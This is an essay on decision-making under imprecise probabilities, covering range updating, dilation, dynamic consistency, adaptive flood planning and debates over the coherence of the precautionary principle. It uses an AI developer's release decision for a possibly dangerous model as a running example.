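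Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people whose probabilities are ranges can make reasonable sequences of decisions. They also defend rules under which refusing both bets is permissible, though not required. That is hard to accept in this case, because the person knows about both offers and is turning down a free $5. Their stronger reply is that the argument against ranges would also show that no two goods are ever incomparable. Someone who can't rank a career in law against one in music could also make a series of choices that leaves her worse off by her own standards. Few people would conclude that she must have an exact exchange rate between the two.

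Elga's example is a useful warning for organisations in any case. A committee that considers safety proposals one at a time, and is allowed to reject any that looks bad under some probability in its range, can turn down two proposals that would have been certain to help if adopted together. The committee should consider such proposals together.

Elga's conclusion that a rational person should have a single credence also matters less for a safety framework than it might seem, because he allows two rational people with the same evidence to have different credences. If half of a company's assessors put the probability of danger at 0.1% and half at 10%, the company still has a range, even though each assessor gave a single number.

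### Publishing the range and the rule

A company that publishes only its decision to delay tells readers very little about the danger. If it also states that the probability lies between 0.1% and 10% and that it uses maximin, a critic can dispute the range and the rule separately and work out how new evidence would change the decision. Under maximin, the company would switch to guarded release once the top of the range fell below 6.5%. Under minimax regret, it would already choose guarded release, and would delay only if the top of the range rose above about 15%.

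The company should choose its decision rule before it sees the range of probabilities. If executives choose the rule afterwards, they can use the range of 0.1% to 10% to justify unguarded release, guarded release or delay, and cite respectable literature for each. Their own attitude toward ambiguity is also a poor guide to choosing the rule, because people outside the company bear most of the harm.

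Someone has to decide which probabilities are credible enough to include in the range. Almost nothing about a new technology is impossible, so a company that included every conceivable probability would end up with 0 to 100%, and it would delay every model under both maximin and minimax regret. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed in 1982 that people rate each probability distribution for reliability and ignore those below some standard. Setting that standard involves the inductive risk that Rudner described, so the range will reflect some of the company's caution. The company should publish the standard with its range, along with the list of options it compared and any number its decision rule needs, such as Hurwicz's weight or the acceptable minimum. Otherwise outsiders could not tell whether its assessors had already widened the range to be safe before the company applied a pessimistic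 rule.

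## Taking in new evidence when probabilities are a range

A company whose evidence leaves a range of probabilities needs a way to revise that range as new test results come in. The usual method is to apply Bayes' rule to each probability in the range separately. Suppose the range is 0.1% to 5% and the company uses the test from the release case, which flags 90% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. A flag multiplies the odds of danger by 18, and a clear result divides them by 9.5, whatever the odds were before.

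In 1993, Gilboa and Schmeidler described a harsher alternative, usually called maximum likelihood updating. The company keeps only the starting probability that gave the observed result the highest chance, then applies Bayes' rule to it.

| | After a flag | After a clear result |
|---|---|---|
| Update every probability | 1.8% to 48.6% | 0.01% to 0.55% |
| Update only the best predictor | 48.6% | 0.01% |

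In the second row, someone who started at 0.1% expected a clear result with probability 94.9%, and someone who started at 5% expected it with probability 90.8%. They predicted it almost equally well, yet the rule discards the pessimist's estimate and the company releases the model without safeguards. If the company updated the whole range and used maximin (judging each option by its worst expected value), it would keep the safeguards.

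A milder version discards only the starting probabilities that fit the evidence poorly. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* models a person who updates only the starting probabilities that pass a plausibility test. If the company kept every starting probability that made the evidence at least half as likely as the best-fitting one did, one result of either kind would eliminate nothing. Two flags from independent tests would eliminate 0.1%, because they are about thirteen times as likely at 5%. Someone has to choose the cut-off, though, and one half is no better justified than one tenth.

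Updating every probability in the range has the opposite fault of never settling the original disagreement. The odds at the top of the range were about 53 times the odds at the bottom before the flag, and they still are afterwards. If the range includes every probability between 0 and 100%, multiplying all the odds by 18 leaves it unchanged, and so does any number of further flags. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) discusses this problem, known as belief inertia, and another called dilation.

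### Dilation

Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study of dilation in 1993. In a standard example, someone tosses a fair coin, so the probability of heads is 1/2. An event *E*, independent of the coin, has a probability *q* that could be anything from 0 to 1. You learn only whether the two "agree", meaning that either the coin landed heads and *E* happened, or the coin landed tails and *E* didn't.

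The probability of agreement is q/2 + (1 − q)/2, which is 1/2 whatever *q* is. Bayes' rule then gives

P(heads | agree) = (q/2) / (1/2) = q

P(heads | disagree) = ((1 − q)/2) / (1/2) = 1 − q

Since *q* could be anything, either answer widens your probability of heads from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) defines dilation as the case where the new range contains the old one whatever you observe. Maximum likelihood updating doesn't prevent dilation here, because the answer was equally likely under every value of *q*.

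The result is more reasonable than it looks, because you have received evidence without knowing which way it points. If *E* is very likely, agreement is strong evidence of heads, and if *E* is very unlikely, it is strong evidence of tails. But the resulting range is a poor basis for a decision. Suppose a bet pays 3 on heads and loses 1 on tails. Its expected value is 1 before the answer, 4q − 1 after "agree" and 3 − 4q after "disagree". Either of the last two could be as low as −1, so under maximin you turn the bet down whichever answer you hear. You know this in advance, so if you would otherwise hear the answer before betting, you should be willing to pay up to 1 not to hear it.

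This can't happen with a single probability. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that it conflicts with Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good's result that free information is worth having before a final decision. Someone with a single probability can always ignore what she learns, and if she acts on it, it's because she expects to gain.

Dilation could easily arise in safety testing. Suppose a company has good evidence that 2% of models like its own are dangerous. Guarded release is then worth 4.86, more than either alternative. A new test flags 10% of models, but nobody knows how its flags relate to danger. The probability of danger after a flag could be anywhere from zero, if no dangerous models are flagged, to 20%, if all of them are. After a clear result, it could be anywhere from zero to about 2.2%. Both ranges contain the original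 2%. Under maximin, the company delays release if the test flags its model and chooses guarded release otherwise. In the worst case, this policy is worth only 4.16, so the company should give up as much as 0.7 to avoid running the test, or else run it and ignore the result.

*When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) supports ignoring new evidence in some cases. It considers an agent who knows the probability of one event but nothing about how a second event is related to it. If the agent updates on the second event, it loses everything it knew about the first. Ignoring the observation does much better when the original probability was close to 0 or 1.

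The trouble comes from changing the worst case halfway through. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007) compares two games against a bookie who chooses the probabilities, before the observation in the first game and after it in the second. If the bookie has to fix *q* first, a person who always takes the coin bet expects to gain 1, whichever *q* he picks. If the bookie can wait, he sets *q* at 0 after "agree" and at 1 after "disagree", and she loses every time. Reapplying maximin after the answer protects her against the bookie who waits. Testing a model doesn't usually change how dangerous it is, so the first game is normally the better description. A human attacker who reads the test results and adapts is a little more like the bookie in the second game.

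### How much a test is worth

Suppose the company could instead commit to a whole plan before seeing the result. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) uses this setup to define the value of information as the value of the best plan that may use the information minus the value of the best plan that may not, both judged by a rule fixed in advance. Under maximin, perfect information then never has negative value. In the coin example, the best plan is to take the bet whatever the answer, so the answer is worth exactly zero, and the harm comes from the company being free to reconsider its plan after learning the answer.

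Iskandar contrasts this figure with the values that people with single credences would calculate. With a range of 0.1% to 10% in the release case, perfect information about the model is worth 9 under maximin, because the company would otherwise delay and get nothing. Someone with a credence of 0.1% would value it at only 1, while someone with a credence of 6.5%, at which guarding and delay are about equally good, would value it at roughly 9.3. An expensive test may therefore be worth its price to one assessor but not to another, and the maximin figure may even fall outside the range of values calculated from single credences.

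### Keeping plans consistent

The bet on the coin is an example of inconsistency over time, in which a person no longer wants to carry out her plan even though nothing unforeseen has happened. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, give an example with an urn of 120 balls. Forty are black and 80 are red or yellow, and the probability of red lies between 1/4 and 5/12. You will learn whether the drawn ball is yellow before choosing between black and red. You win 1 if the ball is yellow or matches your choice.

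Beforehand, the plan to choose red wins with a probability of exactly 2/3, since red and yellow together make up 80 balls. The plan to choose black could win with a probability as low as 7/12. So you plan to choose red. Then you learn that the ball isn't yellow. If you update the whole range, the probability of black is between 4/9 and 4/7, which makes black worth at least 4/9 and red at least only 3/7. You switch to black. (Without the prize for yellow, you would have preferred black all along.)

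There are three main repairs, and each has a drawback. *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) allows only ranges that can't produce such reversals. These ranges, called rectangular sets, contain every combination of a view about what you will learn next with a view about what will follow from each thing you might learn. You can then update every probability, apply maximin at each stage, and never want to abandon an earlier plan.

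For the coin, such a set has to combine "heads is impossible if they agree", which comes from q = 0, with "heads is impossible if they disagree", which comes from q = 1. The set then allows heads a probability of zero from the start, so you turn down the bet before hearing anything. You are consistent, but only because you no longer use the fact that the coin is fair. In the urn, the enlarged set lets the probability of black range from about 26% to 43%, even though you know exactly a third of the balls are black. It also reverses the original plan, since choosing red is now worth at least 4/7 and choosing black at least 7/12.

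Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this drawback using a similar urn example and conclude that consistency is problematic in some settings. They also insist that a rectangular set is not just a list of the probabilities the person considers possible, because it also reflects her reasoning backwards from later choices. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it is a warning for safety frameworks, because a company that published such a set as its estimate would also be publishing part of its decision procedure.

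The set also has to fit the order in which evidence arrives. A set built for learning first whether the ball is yellow generally won't work if people first learn whether it is red. Epstein and Schneider's approach is most natural where people already think one step at a time, as when analysts give a range for the chance that some quantity will rise next year and use the same range every year. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) derive a similar condition in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* for the model in which each probability in the range has a weight.

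### Beliefs that depend on the bet

Hanany and Klibanoff keep the original range and plan but change how the range is updated. When news arrives, they apply Bayes' rule only to some of the probabilities, chosen so that the plan still looks best. In the urn example, you keep the probabilities that make red at least as likely as black if yellow wins a prize, and those that make black at least as likely as red if it doesn't.

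For the coin, you had planned to take the bet, so after "agree" you may keep only values of *q* of at least 1/4, where 4q − 1 is not negative. After "disagree" you keep only values up to 3/4. You then take the bet either way, as you should. If the bet pays 1.5 on heads instead of 3, it is still worth taking beforehand, but the cut-off after "agree" rises to 0.4. The lower payoff alone has changed your range for heads from 25–100% to 40–100%, even though the coin, the event and the answer are the same.

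Belief revision depends on the decision here because you discard some values of *q* only to avoid upsetting the plan, even though they predicted the answer as well as the others did. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that, in general, no rule of the kind they study can keep maximin plans consistent without taking account of which options were available. In a variant of the urn with a hedging option, the two sets of updated probabilities don't even overlap.

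An assessor who followed this method would need to know what the company planned to do before saying how likely danger is now. A regulator and a university reading the same test would need different updated ranges, which would defeat Jeffrey's hope that one estimate could serve many decisions. The company can act the same way more honestly by updating the whole range, publishing it, and still carrying out the plan it adopted before the test. Readers would then see the apparent conflict between the range and the action, and the company would have to explain that it had promised in advance to act this way.

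Epstein and Schneider object to any method that lets choices depend on events that can no longer happen. They make this objection to a different model, which economists borrowed from engineering. In that model, two consumers who have the same wealth and face the same prices from now on can choose differently because they would have faced different prices in an event that never occurred. Hanany and Klibanoff accept this kind of dependence and give up consequentialism, the principle that choices should depend only on what can still happen.

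### Planning around your later self

In *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, Siniscalchi (2010) accepts the inconsistency and asks what a person should do if she can foresee it. The idea goes back to Robert Strotz, who in the 1950s recommended choosing "the best plan among those that [s]he will actually follow".

In Siniscalchi's example, 30 of an urn's 90 balls are amber and the rest are blue or green in unknown proportion. You can take a safe option or a contingent bet. The safe option pays 1 if the ball is green and 1/2 otherwise. The contingent bet also pays 1 if the ball is green, and if it isn't, you are told so and then bet on amber or blue. The contingent bet is worth 2/3 if you go on to choose blue and at least 1/3 if you choose amber, while the safe option is worth at least 1/2. You would most like to take the contingent bet and then choose blue, but you know you will choose amber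 once you learn the ball isn't green, so you take the safe option.

In the coin example, such a person refuses to hear the answer. Siniscalchi argues that this needn't be paradoxical, because the person doesn't dislike information itself but gives it up to control what she does later, as people do when they leave their credit cards at home. She still ends up with 1/2, while someone who could commit to a plan in advance would get 2/3, and she gets the 1/2 only if she predicts her future choices correctly. To do the same, a company would have to predict the choices of executives it hasn't yet hired.

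### Whether the costs are too high

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, think the whole programme should have stopped at this point. They argue that if Ellsberg's choices are rational, then so are behaviours that most economists would call absurd, such as refusing information or letting irrelevant sunk costs affect a decision. Sunk costs affect the decision in Hanany and Klibanoff's urn example, where two people know the ball isn't yellow and face the same choice between black and red, but choose differently because one of them would have won a prize if it had been yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein add that the sets of probabilities in these models have little to do with beliefs in the ordinary sense.

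In a reply, *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling* argues that many of the arguments don't apply to several of the newer models, and that urns are the wrong examples for showing why caution under ambiguity is appealing. The second point seems right, because people can bet on coloured balls without an elaborate theory, but a regulator with three incompatible models of an epidemic has a harder problem. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein credited the founders of research on ambiguity with exposing a weakness in Bayesian methods, which don't explain what makes a belief reasonable or how people should form one.

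The critique is strongest against the claim that one can combine a range that reports only the evidence, Bayes' rule applied to the whole range, maximin at every stage, and plans that one keeps to. The coin and urn examples rule that combination out. But using a single credence instead brings back Levi's complaint that such a number can be arbitrary. An organisation is also better placed than a person to make a plan and keep to it, because it can write the plan down and have somebody else enforce it.

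### Triggers meant to be revisited

Flood and drought planners have built revision into their plans. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) recommend committing to a few short-term actions and mapping the options that could follow. Planners work out the conditions under which each action would stop working. They then choose measurements to monitor (signposts) and set the values that will trigger the next step.

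Suppose a sea wall can cope with half a metre of sea-level rise. It will last a century if the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, and fifty years if it rises 10. To decide when to start building the next wall, planners need to measure the sea level and know how long construction would take, but they don't need to agree on the probability of either rate.

London's flood defences depend on a plan of this kind, Thames Estuary 2100, which England's Environment Agency published in 2012. The plan benefits 1.42 million people and £321 billion of residential property. The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, people and property. According to its *Aims and objectives*, the agency reviews these indicators every five years and must update the plan at least every ten. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews* reports that the ten-year review found that sea-level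 rise in the estuary had accelerated over recent decades and that defences were deteriorating faster.

The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* brought forward the deadline for adapting defences upstream of the Thames Barrier by 15 years, to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the Barrier's successor from 2050 to 2040. The chosen option has to be in place by 2070, so the new date allows thirty years for design and construction. The agency kept every option for the successor open. It could make these changes without having decided in 2012 how fast the sea would rise.

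The plan succeeds partly because of its signposts. Everyone agrees that a higher sea makes flooding more likely, so a tide gauge reading can't leave the planners less certain about which way to move. The test with unexplained flags would make a very poor signpost, and a saturated test would be little better. AI companies also have far less time. The Thames planners can wait five years between reviews because the sea rises only millimetres a year, while a company may train several stronger models in a year.

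Fixed review dates are easier to copy. The Environment Agency knew when it would next review its plan before it had the gauge readings, whereas Anthropic can reword a threshold without notice.

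## Whether a precautionary principle can be a consistent rule

Since the 1980s, governments have promised in environmental treaties to follow a precautionary principle, which calls for acting against a serious possible harm before science has established it. The principle appeals to people in deep uncertainty because it seems to need neither a single credence nor a range of credences. In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that the principle cannot be a rational rule for choosing what to do. Whether his argument matters depends on what the principle governs, and most official versions leave that unclear.

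### Three readings of one sentence

People read the precautionary principle as a rule about evidence, choice or procedure. As a rule about evidence, it requires weaker proof of danger than scientists normally do. As a rule about choice, it determines which option to select, such as banning a pesticide. As a rule about procedure, it governs how people reach the decision, for example by making the manufacturer prove that the pesticide is safe.

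Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration combines elements of evidence, procedure and choice. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, it says that "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to postpone cost-effective measures. The mention of certainty concerns evidence. The ban on citing uncertainty as a reason for delay is procedural, because it removes one argument from the debate. A government can comply and still do nothing if it gives another reason, such as the price. "Cost-effective" concerns the choice itself, but the principle gives no rule for weighing a known cost against a harm of unknown probability. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of risky experiments, treats Principle 15 as partly a claim about the burden of proof.

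About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at Wingspread in 1998. Under their statement, precautionary measures "should be taken" against threats to health or the environment even if some causal links are not fully established, and whoever proposes an activity bears the burden of proof. As the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* points out, this version is not limited to serious or irreversible damage. Someone who objects to the Wingspread statement may be objecting to its standard of evidence, its demand for action or where it places the burden of proof, and answering one of these objections does not answer the others.

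### Peterson's theorem

Peterson's 2006 paper, "The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent", is about the principle as a decision rule. He took a version so weak that he thought every supporter would have to accept it, and proved that it conflicts with three general conditions on rational choice.

In the list below, X ≻ Y means that one should prefer X to Y, X ~ Y means that they are equally good, and X ≽ Y means that X is at least as good as Y. L_X(f) is the likelihood that X leads to a fatal outcome *f*, where "fatal" covers anything bad enough to call for precaution. The likelihoods need not be numbers, as long as people can say which is greater. The sign ≫ means "sufficiently more likely than".

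- Precaution: if two acts could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, neither of them negligibly unlikely, and X is sufficiently more likely to do so, one should prefer Y. In symbols, L_X(f) ≫ L_Y(f) ⇒ Y ≻ X.
- Archimedes: if a nonfatal outcome *b* becomes more likely relative to a better one, *a*, some non-negligible cut in the likelihood of *f* exactly makes up for it. So for a given X there is a Y with L_Y(a) < L_X(a), L_Y(b) > L_X(b), L_Y(f) < L_X(f) and Y ~ X.
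- Total order: people can rank any two acts, and their rankings are transitive. Either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, and if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Dominance: if Y has at least as good an outcome as X in every state *s*, one should not prefer X. In symbols, Y(s) ≽ X(s) for all s ⇒ not X ≻ Y.

Peterson (2007), in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, explains the Archimedes condition with a medical example. A treatment becomes slightly worse if it is more likely to cause a fever and less likely to cause only a headache, but some reduction in the risk of death would make it as attractive as before.

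*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) illustrates the condition with two gambles. Suppose only the loss of 10 counts as fatal.

| Result | +10 | +5 | −5 | −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance under X | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Chance under Y | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |

Both gambles have an expected value of zero, so someone who makes trade-offs in this way finds them equally good: X ~ Y. But X is more likely than Y to be fatal, by 25% to 15%. If that difference is sufficient, Precaution requires Y ≻ X. Nobody can prefer Y to X and also find the two equally good, so the conditions contradict each other. If ten percentage points were too small a difference to count, one could make several such exchanges in a row and use transitivity to compare the first gamble with the last. (This version of the proof does not use Dominance.)

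Peterson also proved a theorem about a cruder principle, under which two acts are equally good if they are equally likely to be fatal. Suppose one policy has a 1% chance of killing a million people and a 0.1% chance of killing a thousand, while another has a 0.1% chance of killing a million and a 1% chance of killing a thousand. Each has a 1.1% chance of being fatal, so the crude principle ranks them equally. A defender of precaution can reject this principle, since the second policy is obviously better.

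A precautionary principle can be a consistent rule if avoiding catastrophe takes absolute priority. People would then choose the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe and consider benefits only to break ties. This gives a complete and transitive ranking, but it violates the Archimedean condition at every level of risk, because no benefit can justify even the smallest increase in the probability of catastrophe. People would have to prefer a risk of 1.000 in a million to one of 1.001 in a million, a difference of one in a billion. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the safer option would save eight lives on average, and the rule would require choosing it over a vaccine that would save a hundred thousand. Exact ties almost never happen, so in practice benefits would almost never count.

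### Whether the premises are too strong

Boyer-Kassem accepts that Peterson's proof is valid but rejects its premises. He argues that the theorem requires a list of the possible outcomes, so it does not cover the cases for which people most want the principle. Nobody had such a list when manufacturers began to use chlorofluorocarbons, which turned out to destroy ozone in the stratosphere. The same was true of the cattle disease BSE before anyone knew that it could cause a fatal brain disease in humans.

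This objection limits the theorem but provides no alternative rule. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) replies that nobody has formulated a plausible and precise rule, cautious or otherwise, for people who know they cannot list the outcomes. He adds that a general principle is wrong if it fails in the simple cases it covers. This reply does not apply to those who want to use the precautionary principle only for complete surprises, but many defenders also use it for dangers they can describe and roughly compare.

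Boyer-Kassem also objects that Peterson's version of Precaution considers only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. In his example, a repair team can try either of two methods to fix a leaking nuclear plant. Suppose method Y kills the team in one state of the world, which has a 10% chance, and method X kills it in five states, which have a chance of about 4% each. Peterson's formula compares 10% with 4% and favours X, although X has about a 20% chance of killing the team. Stefánsson answers that states with identical results should count as one state, and that the formula is meant only for acts with a single fatal outcome. This answer seems reasonable, since the table of gambles has only one fatal outcome and the contradiction still arises.

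The most important dispute is about the Archimedes condition. Boyer-Kassem thinks that calling an outcome fatal means that ordinary benefits cannot make up for it, so nobody who accepts precaution should accept Archimedes. Daniel Steel, who wrote a book-length defence of the principle, objects to the word "exactly" in the condition. If people can sort outcomes only into categories such as "good", "poor" and "catastrophic", and evidence only into "some" and "strong", they cannot say which change in one precisely offsets a change in the other.

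Stefánsson responds to Steel's point by weakening the condition to say that a better chance of ordinary goods can make up for, or more than make up for, some non-negligible increase in the risk of a fatal outcome. He notes that most people support AI research even if they know of warnings that it could end in catastrophe, because it promises fewer traffic deaths and better medical diagnoses. Someone can accept this weaker condition and still think that fatal and nonfatal outcomes have no common unit of value. Freedom and pleasure may have no exact exchange rate either, but a life with a great deal of pleasure and a little freedom can still be at least as good as one with very little of both.

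### Deep uncertainty and values that resist comparison

Peterson assumed that people can rank every pair of acts. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, drops this assumption and also allows for events whose likelihoods nobody can compare. He replaces preferences with a choice function, which selects the acceptable options from any menu. Two acceptable options may be equally good, or there may be no fact about which is better. The likelihood comparisons can come from a range of probability assignments, in which case one event counts as more likely than another only if it is more likely under every assignment in the range.

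In this setting, Precaution becomes the requirement that if Y is sufficiently more likely than X to end in catastrophe, only X is acceptable:

C({X, Y}) = {X}

Stewart reduces Archimedes to the claim that there is at least one pair of options where Y is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe, no outcome is negligibly unlikely, and Y is nevertheless acceptable:

Y is in C({X, Y})

These two statements contradict each other in a single step, so appealing to deep uncertainty or incomparable values does not exempt Precaution from the theorem. But the proof is so short because Precaution rules out a certain kind of trade-off in every case, and Stewart's Archimedes requires one exception. Stewart admits that his condition hardly resembles an Archimedean condition any more. His theorem clearly shows what a defender of Precaution has to deny, but the reason to think that the exception exists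 has to come from examples like the vaccine.

Stewart suggests applying trade-offs first and precaution second. People would keep only the options that are best under at least one probability in their range (Levi's test of E-admissibility), then use maximin expected utility to choose among those. In the release case, suppose that the probability of danger is between 0.1% and 10% and that the company can also publish the study from the regret example (−1 if the model is safe, 70 if it is dangerous). Delay is then never the best option, since guarded release beats it below about 6.5% and the study beats it above about 1.4%. The company therefore drops delay and publishes the study, whose worst expected utility is −0.93, compared with −3.7 for guarded release and −91 for unguarded release. Under maximin alone it would delay, because delay is worth 0 in every case.

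This rule is consistent and includes precaution, but only as the second step. Paul Bartha and his co-authors reverse the order, so that people first avoid catastrophe and then maximise expected utility. Their order fits the principle's original spirit better, but it risks bringing back the problem of choosing between probabilities of 1.000 and 1.001 in a million.

### Small differences and thresholds

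A defender of the principle could avoid that choice by ignoring small differences in risk or any risk below a threshold. Stefánsson proves that each of these changes conflicts with another condition.

Suppose that regulators overlook any difference of less than 1 in a million. Policy A has a 1.0 in a million risk of catastrophe. Policy B adds 0.4 in a million, along with benefits that make it at least as good as A. Policy C adds the same again, and so does D, which brings the risk to 2.2 in a million. Then

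B ≽ A, C ≽ B and D ≽ C, so by transitivity D ≽ A

But D is riskier than A by 1.2 in a million, which is too much to overlook, so Precaution requires A ≻ D. If regulators give up transitivity to escape this contradiction and compare each new proposal only with the last one they approved, an industry can get them to accept any level of risk in small steps.

A threshold does not have this problem. Suppose regulators must prefer an option with a risk of at most 1 in a million to any option above that limit, and may make trade-offs between options below it. They can rank all the policies transitively. But now suppose that two useful pesticides each add a risk of 0.6 in a million. Regulators approve each on its own, yet they must reject the pair, which has a risk of about 1.2 in a million. This violates what Stefánsson calls sub-alternative dominance. If two alternatives P and Q divide into matching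 parts, the condition is

Q_i ≽ P_i for every part i ⇒ Q ≽ P

For example, someone who would rather live in Boston than Miami in every season should also prefer Boston for the whole year. The condition applies only if the parts do not affect each other. A person may reasonably want a few drinks on any given evening without wanting them every evening, because the harm builds up. Stefánsson's result holds even for pesticides that do not interact.

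He concludes that regulators with a threshold would have to consider, all at once, every chemical anyone might ever submit for approval. That is impossible, but sub-alternative dominance is still the best condition for a defender of the precautionary principle to give up. A regulator who limits total risk has to consider the total, as HSE already does for industrial sites. A pesticide regulator could give each product a tenth of the limit and keep a running total. It would sometimes reject a good product because worse ones had already used up the limit, and would then have to decide whether to withdraw an old approval. This is a drawback, but a much smaller one than ignoring all benefits or having circular rankings.

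The rule also has to override trade-offs at the threshold itself. If the limit is 1.000 in a million, regulators must still prefer a risk of 1.000 to one of 1.001, however large the benefit of accepting the higher risk. Stefánsson therefore has to exempt risks exactly at the threshold from his weaker version of Archimedes. A defender of precaution needs an argument like HSE's appeal to fairness to justify this preference, because weighing costs against benefits does not justify it.

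### When precautions are dangerous too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects instead that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) calls it "literally paralyzing" because inaction and strict regulation also create risks to health, safety or the environment. Stefánsson's example of solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet artificially, illustrates this. Using it might cause an unforeseen ecological disaster, and not using it might allow disastrous warming. A principle that rules out any option that might lead to disaster would therefore rule out both.

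The objection succeeds against a principle that any conceivable risk can trigger. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the risks of acting and not acting are seldom equally balanced. Steel builds this reply into the principle. He starts from a procedural rule that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction against a serious threat. Sunstein considers such rules trivial, but Steel thinks they exclude any decision method that requires precise probabilities.

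To get a recommendation from a precautionary principle, people must specify a harm, a standard of knowledge and a precaution, and adjust them to one another. Steel calls this adjustment proportionality, which has two parts. Consistency means that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test. In practice, people set a safety target and then look for the least demanding standard of knowledge that does not forbid everything. Jonathan Birch's rules for animals that may be sentient also require precautions to be proportionate.

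"A disaster is possible" is too weak a standard, because it counts against both using geoengineering and not using it. A stricter standard would require a well-tested model of how the disaster would come about. Dangerous warming meets this standard, but an unforeseen ecological disaster caused by geoengineering doesn't, so the principle would no longer forbid geoengineering. If cutting emissions would reach the same target at a lower cost, it would be the more efficient choice.

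Steel's method removes the paralysis by discounting the danger that people understand least. Chlorofluorocarbons would have passed the same test before anyone had modeled their effect on ozone. The method also cannot help when the evidence for two dangers is equally good, because any standard that admits one admits the other. People then have to compare how likely and how bad the two dangers are, which is the kind of trade-off the principle was supposed to limit. Steel also means something different by consistency than Peterson does. A version of the principle that never recommends against its own precaution can still conflict with Peterson's Archimedes condition, and Steel accepts that Peterson's Precaution condition follows from his own principle.

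### Keeping only the rule about evidence

Peterson wants to keep the principle as a rule about what to believe. His example is a London drug trial in March 2006, in which six healthy volunteers received the antibody TGN1412 at almost the same time and became critically ill. He argues that the researchers would have been more careful if they had believed the drug to be dangerous until they had good evidence of its safety. But even a 1% credence in a severe reaction would have been enough to justify waiting to see how one volunteer fared before treating the next, because waiting would have done so little harm.

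He mainly proposes that risk assessors should worry more about missing a real hazard than about raising a false alarm. He rejects a reversed burden of proof because he thinks people who already believe that genetically modified food is safe should not change their minds without a reason. This is hard to reconcile with his advice to presume a new drug dangerous, unless the presumption applies only to people who have no opinion yet.

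Suppose an agency tests 1,000 substances, of which 100 are hazardous. A conventional test flags 5% of the safe substances and misses 40% of the hazardous ones. A precautionary test flags 20% of the safe ones and misses 10% of the hazardous ones.

| | Hazards missed | False alarms | Flagged substances that are hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional test | 40 | 45 | 57% |
| Precautionary test | 10 | 180 | 33% |

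The precautionary test misses 30 fewer hazards but raises 135 more false alarms, so it is better if a miss is more than 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm. But when this test flags a substance, a well-informed person should be only 33% confident that the substance is hazardous. The agency may have good reason to treat the substance as hazardous for now, but it would be wrong to believe that the substance probably is hazardous.

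Juzaszek (2025), in *Doxastic Precautionary Principle as Political Encroachment*, defends a subtler version, in which high stakes change how much evidence a legislature needs before it forms a belief. He uses the philosopher Keith DeRose's example of a man who remembers that his bank was open on a recent Saturday and says he knows it will be open tomorrow. When a large cheque depends on it, the man no longer says he knows and goes in to check. But in DeRose's telling, he is as confident as before. The stakes have changed what he should do given that confidence, and a legislature that reports its credence does not need a separate standard for belief.

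Peterson's rule also requires considering all the experts, not only the most prominent ones. This requirement is still defensible, but not as he formulates it, because he allows a decision-maker to believe anything that at least some experts believe. Elkin (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, objects that a decision-maker could then side with the famous experts and disregard the rest. If one doctor gives a treatment a 30% chance of working and another gives it 90%, Elkin would have the decision-maker keep both figures, because their average of 60% conceals the disagreement. To act on the two figures, Elkin suggests rules such as maximin, so precaution returns as part of a decision rule.

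Much useful guidance can therefore be kept as a rule about evidence. Agencies can use tests that rarely miss a hazard, set temporary assumptions for substances they have not yet tested, and report the full range of expert opinion. But Peterson's theorem still applies if an agency bans whatever its test flags, because the test and the ban together form a decision rule. If no number of false alarms could outweigh one missed hazard, the agency would have to flag all 1,000 substances. To flag fewer, it has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, which is the kind of trade-off the Archimedes condition requires.

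## Precautions for beings that may be sentient

An agency that bans whatever its tests flag is using one rule to decide when the evidence is strong enough and another to decide what to do about it. In 2017 the philosopher Jonathan Birch wrote out both rules for animals that may be able to suffer. Other writers had often said that such animals deserve the benefit of the doubt, but without specifying how much evidence was needed or how the animals should be protected.

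### One rule for evidence and one for action

*Animal sentience and the precautionary principle* (Birch, 2017) adapts the wording of the Rio Declaration to animal welfare, then splits the resulting principle into two parts.

He calls the first rule BAR, because it sets an evidential bar. Under this rule, lawmakers have enough evidence to treat a whole order of animals as sentient, for the purposes of animal protection law, once experiments of normal scientific quality have found a single credible indicator in any one of its species. (An order is a large biological group, such as the decapod crustaceans, which include crabs, lobsters, crayfish and prawns.) Under the second rule, ACT, lawmakers should aim to extend animal protection law to every animal that meets this standard.

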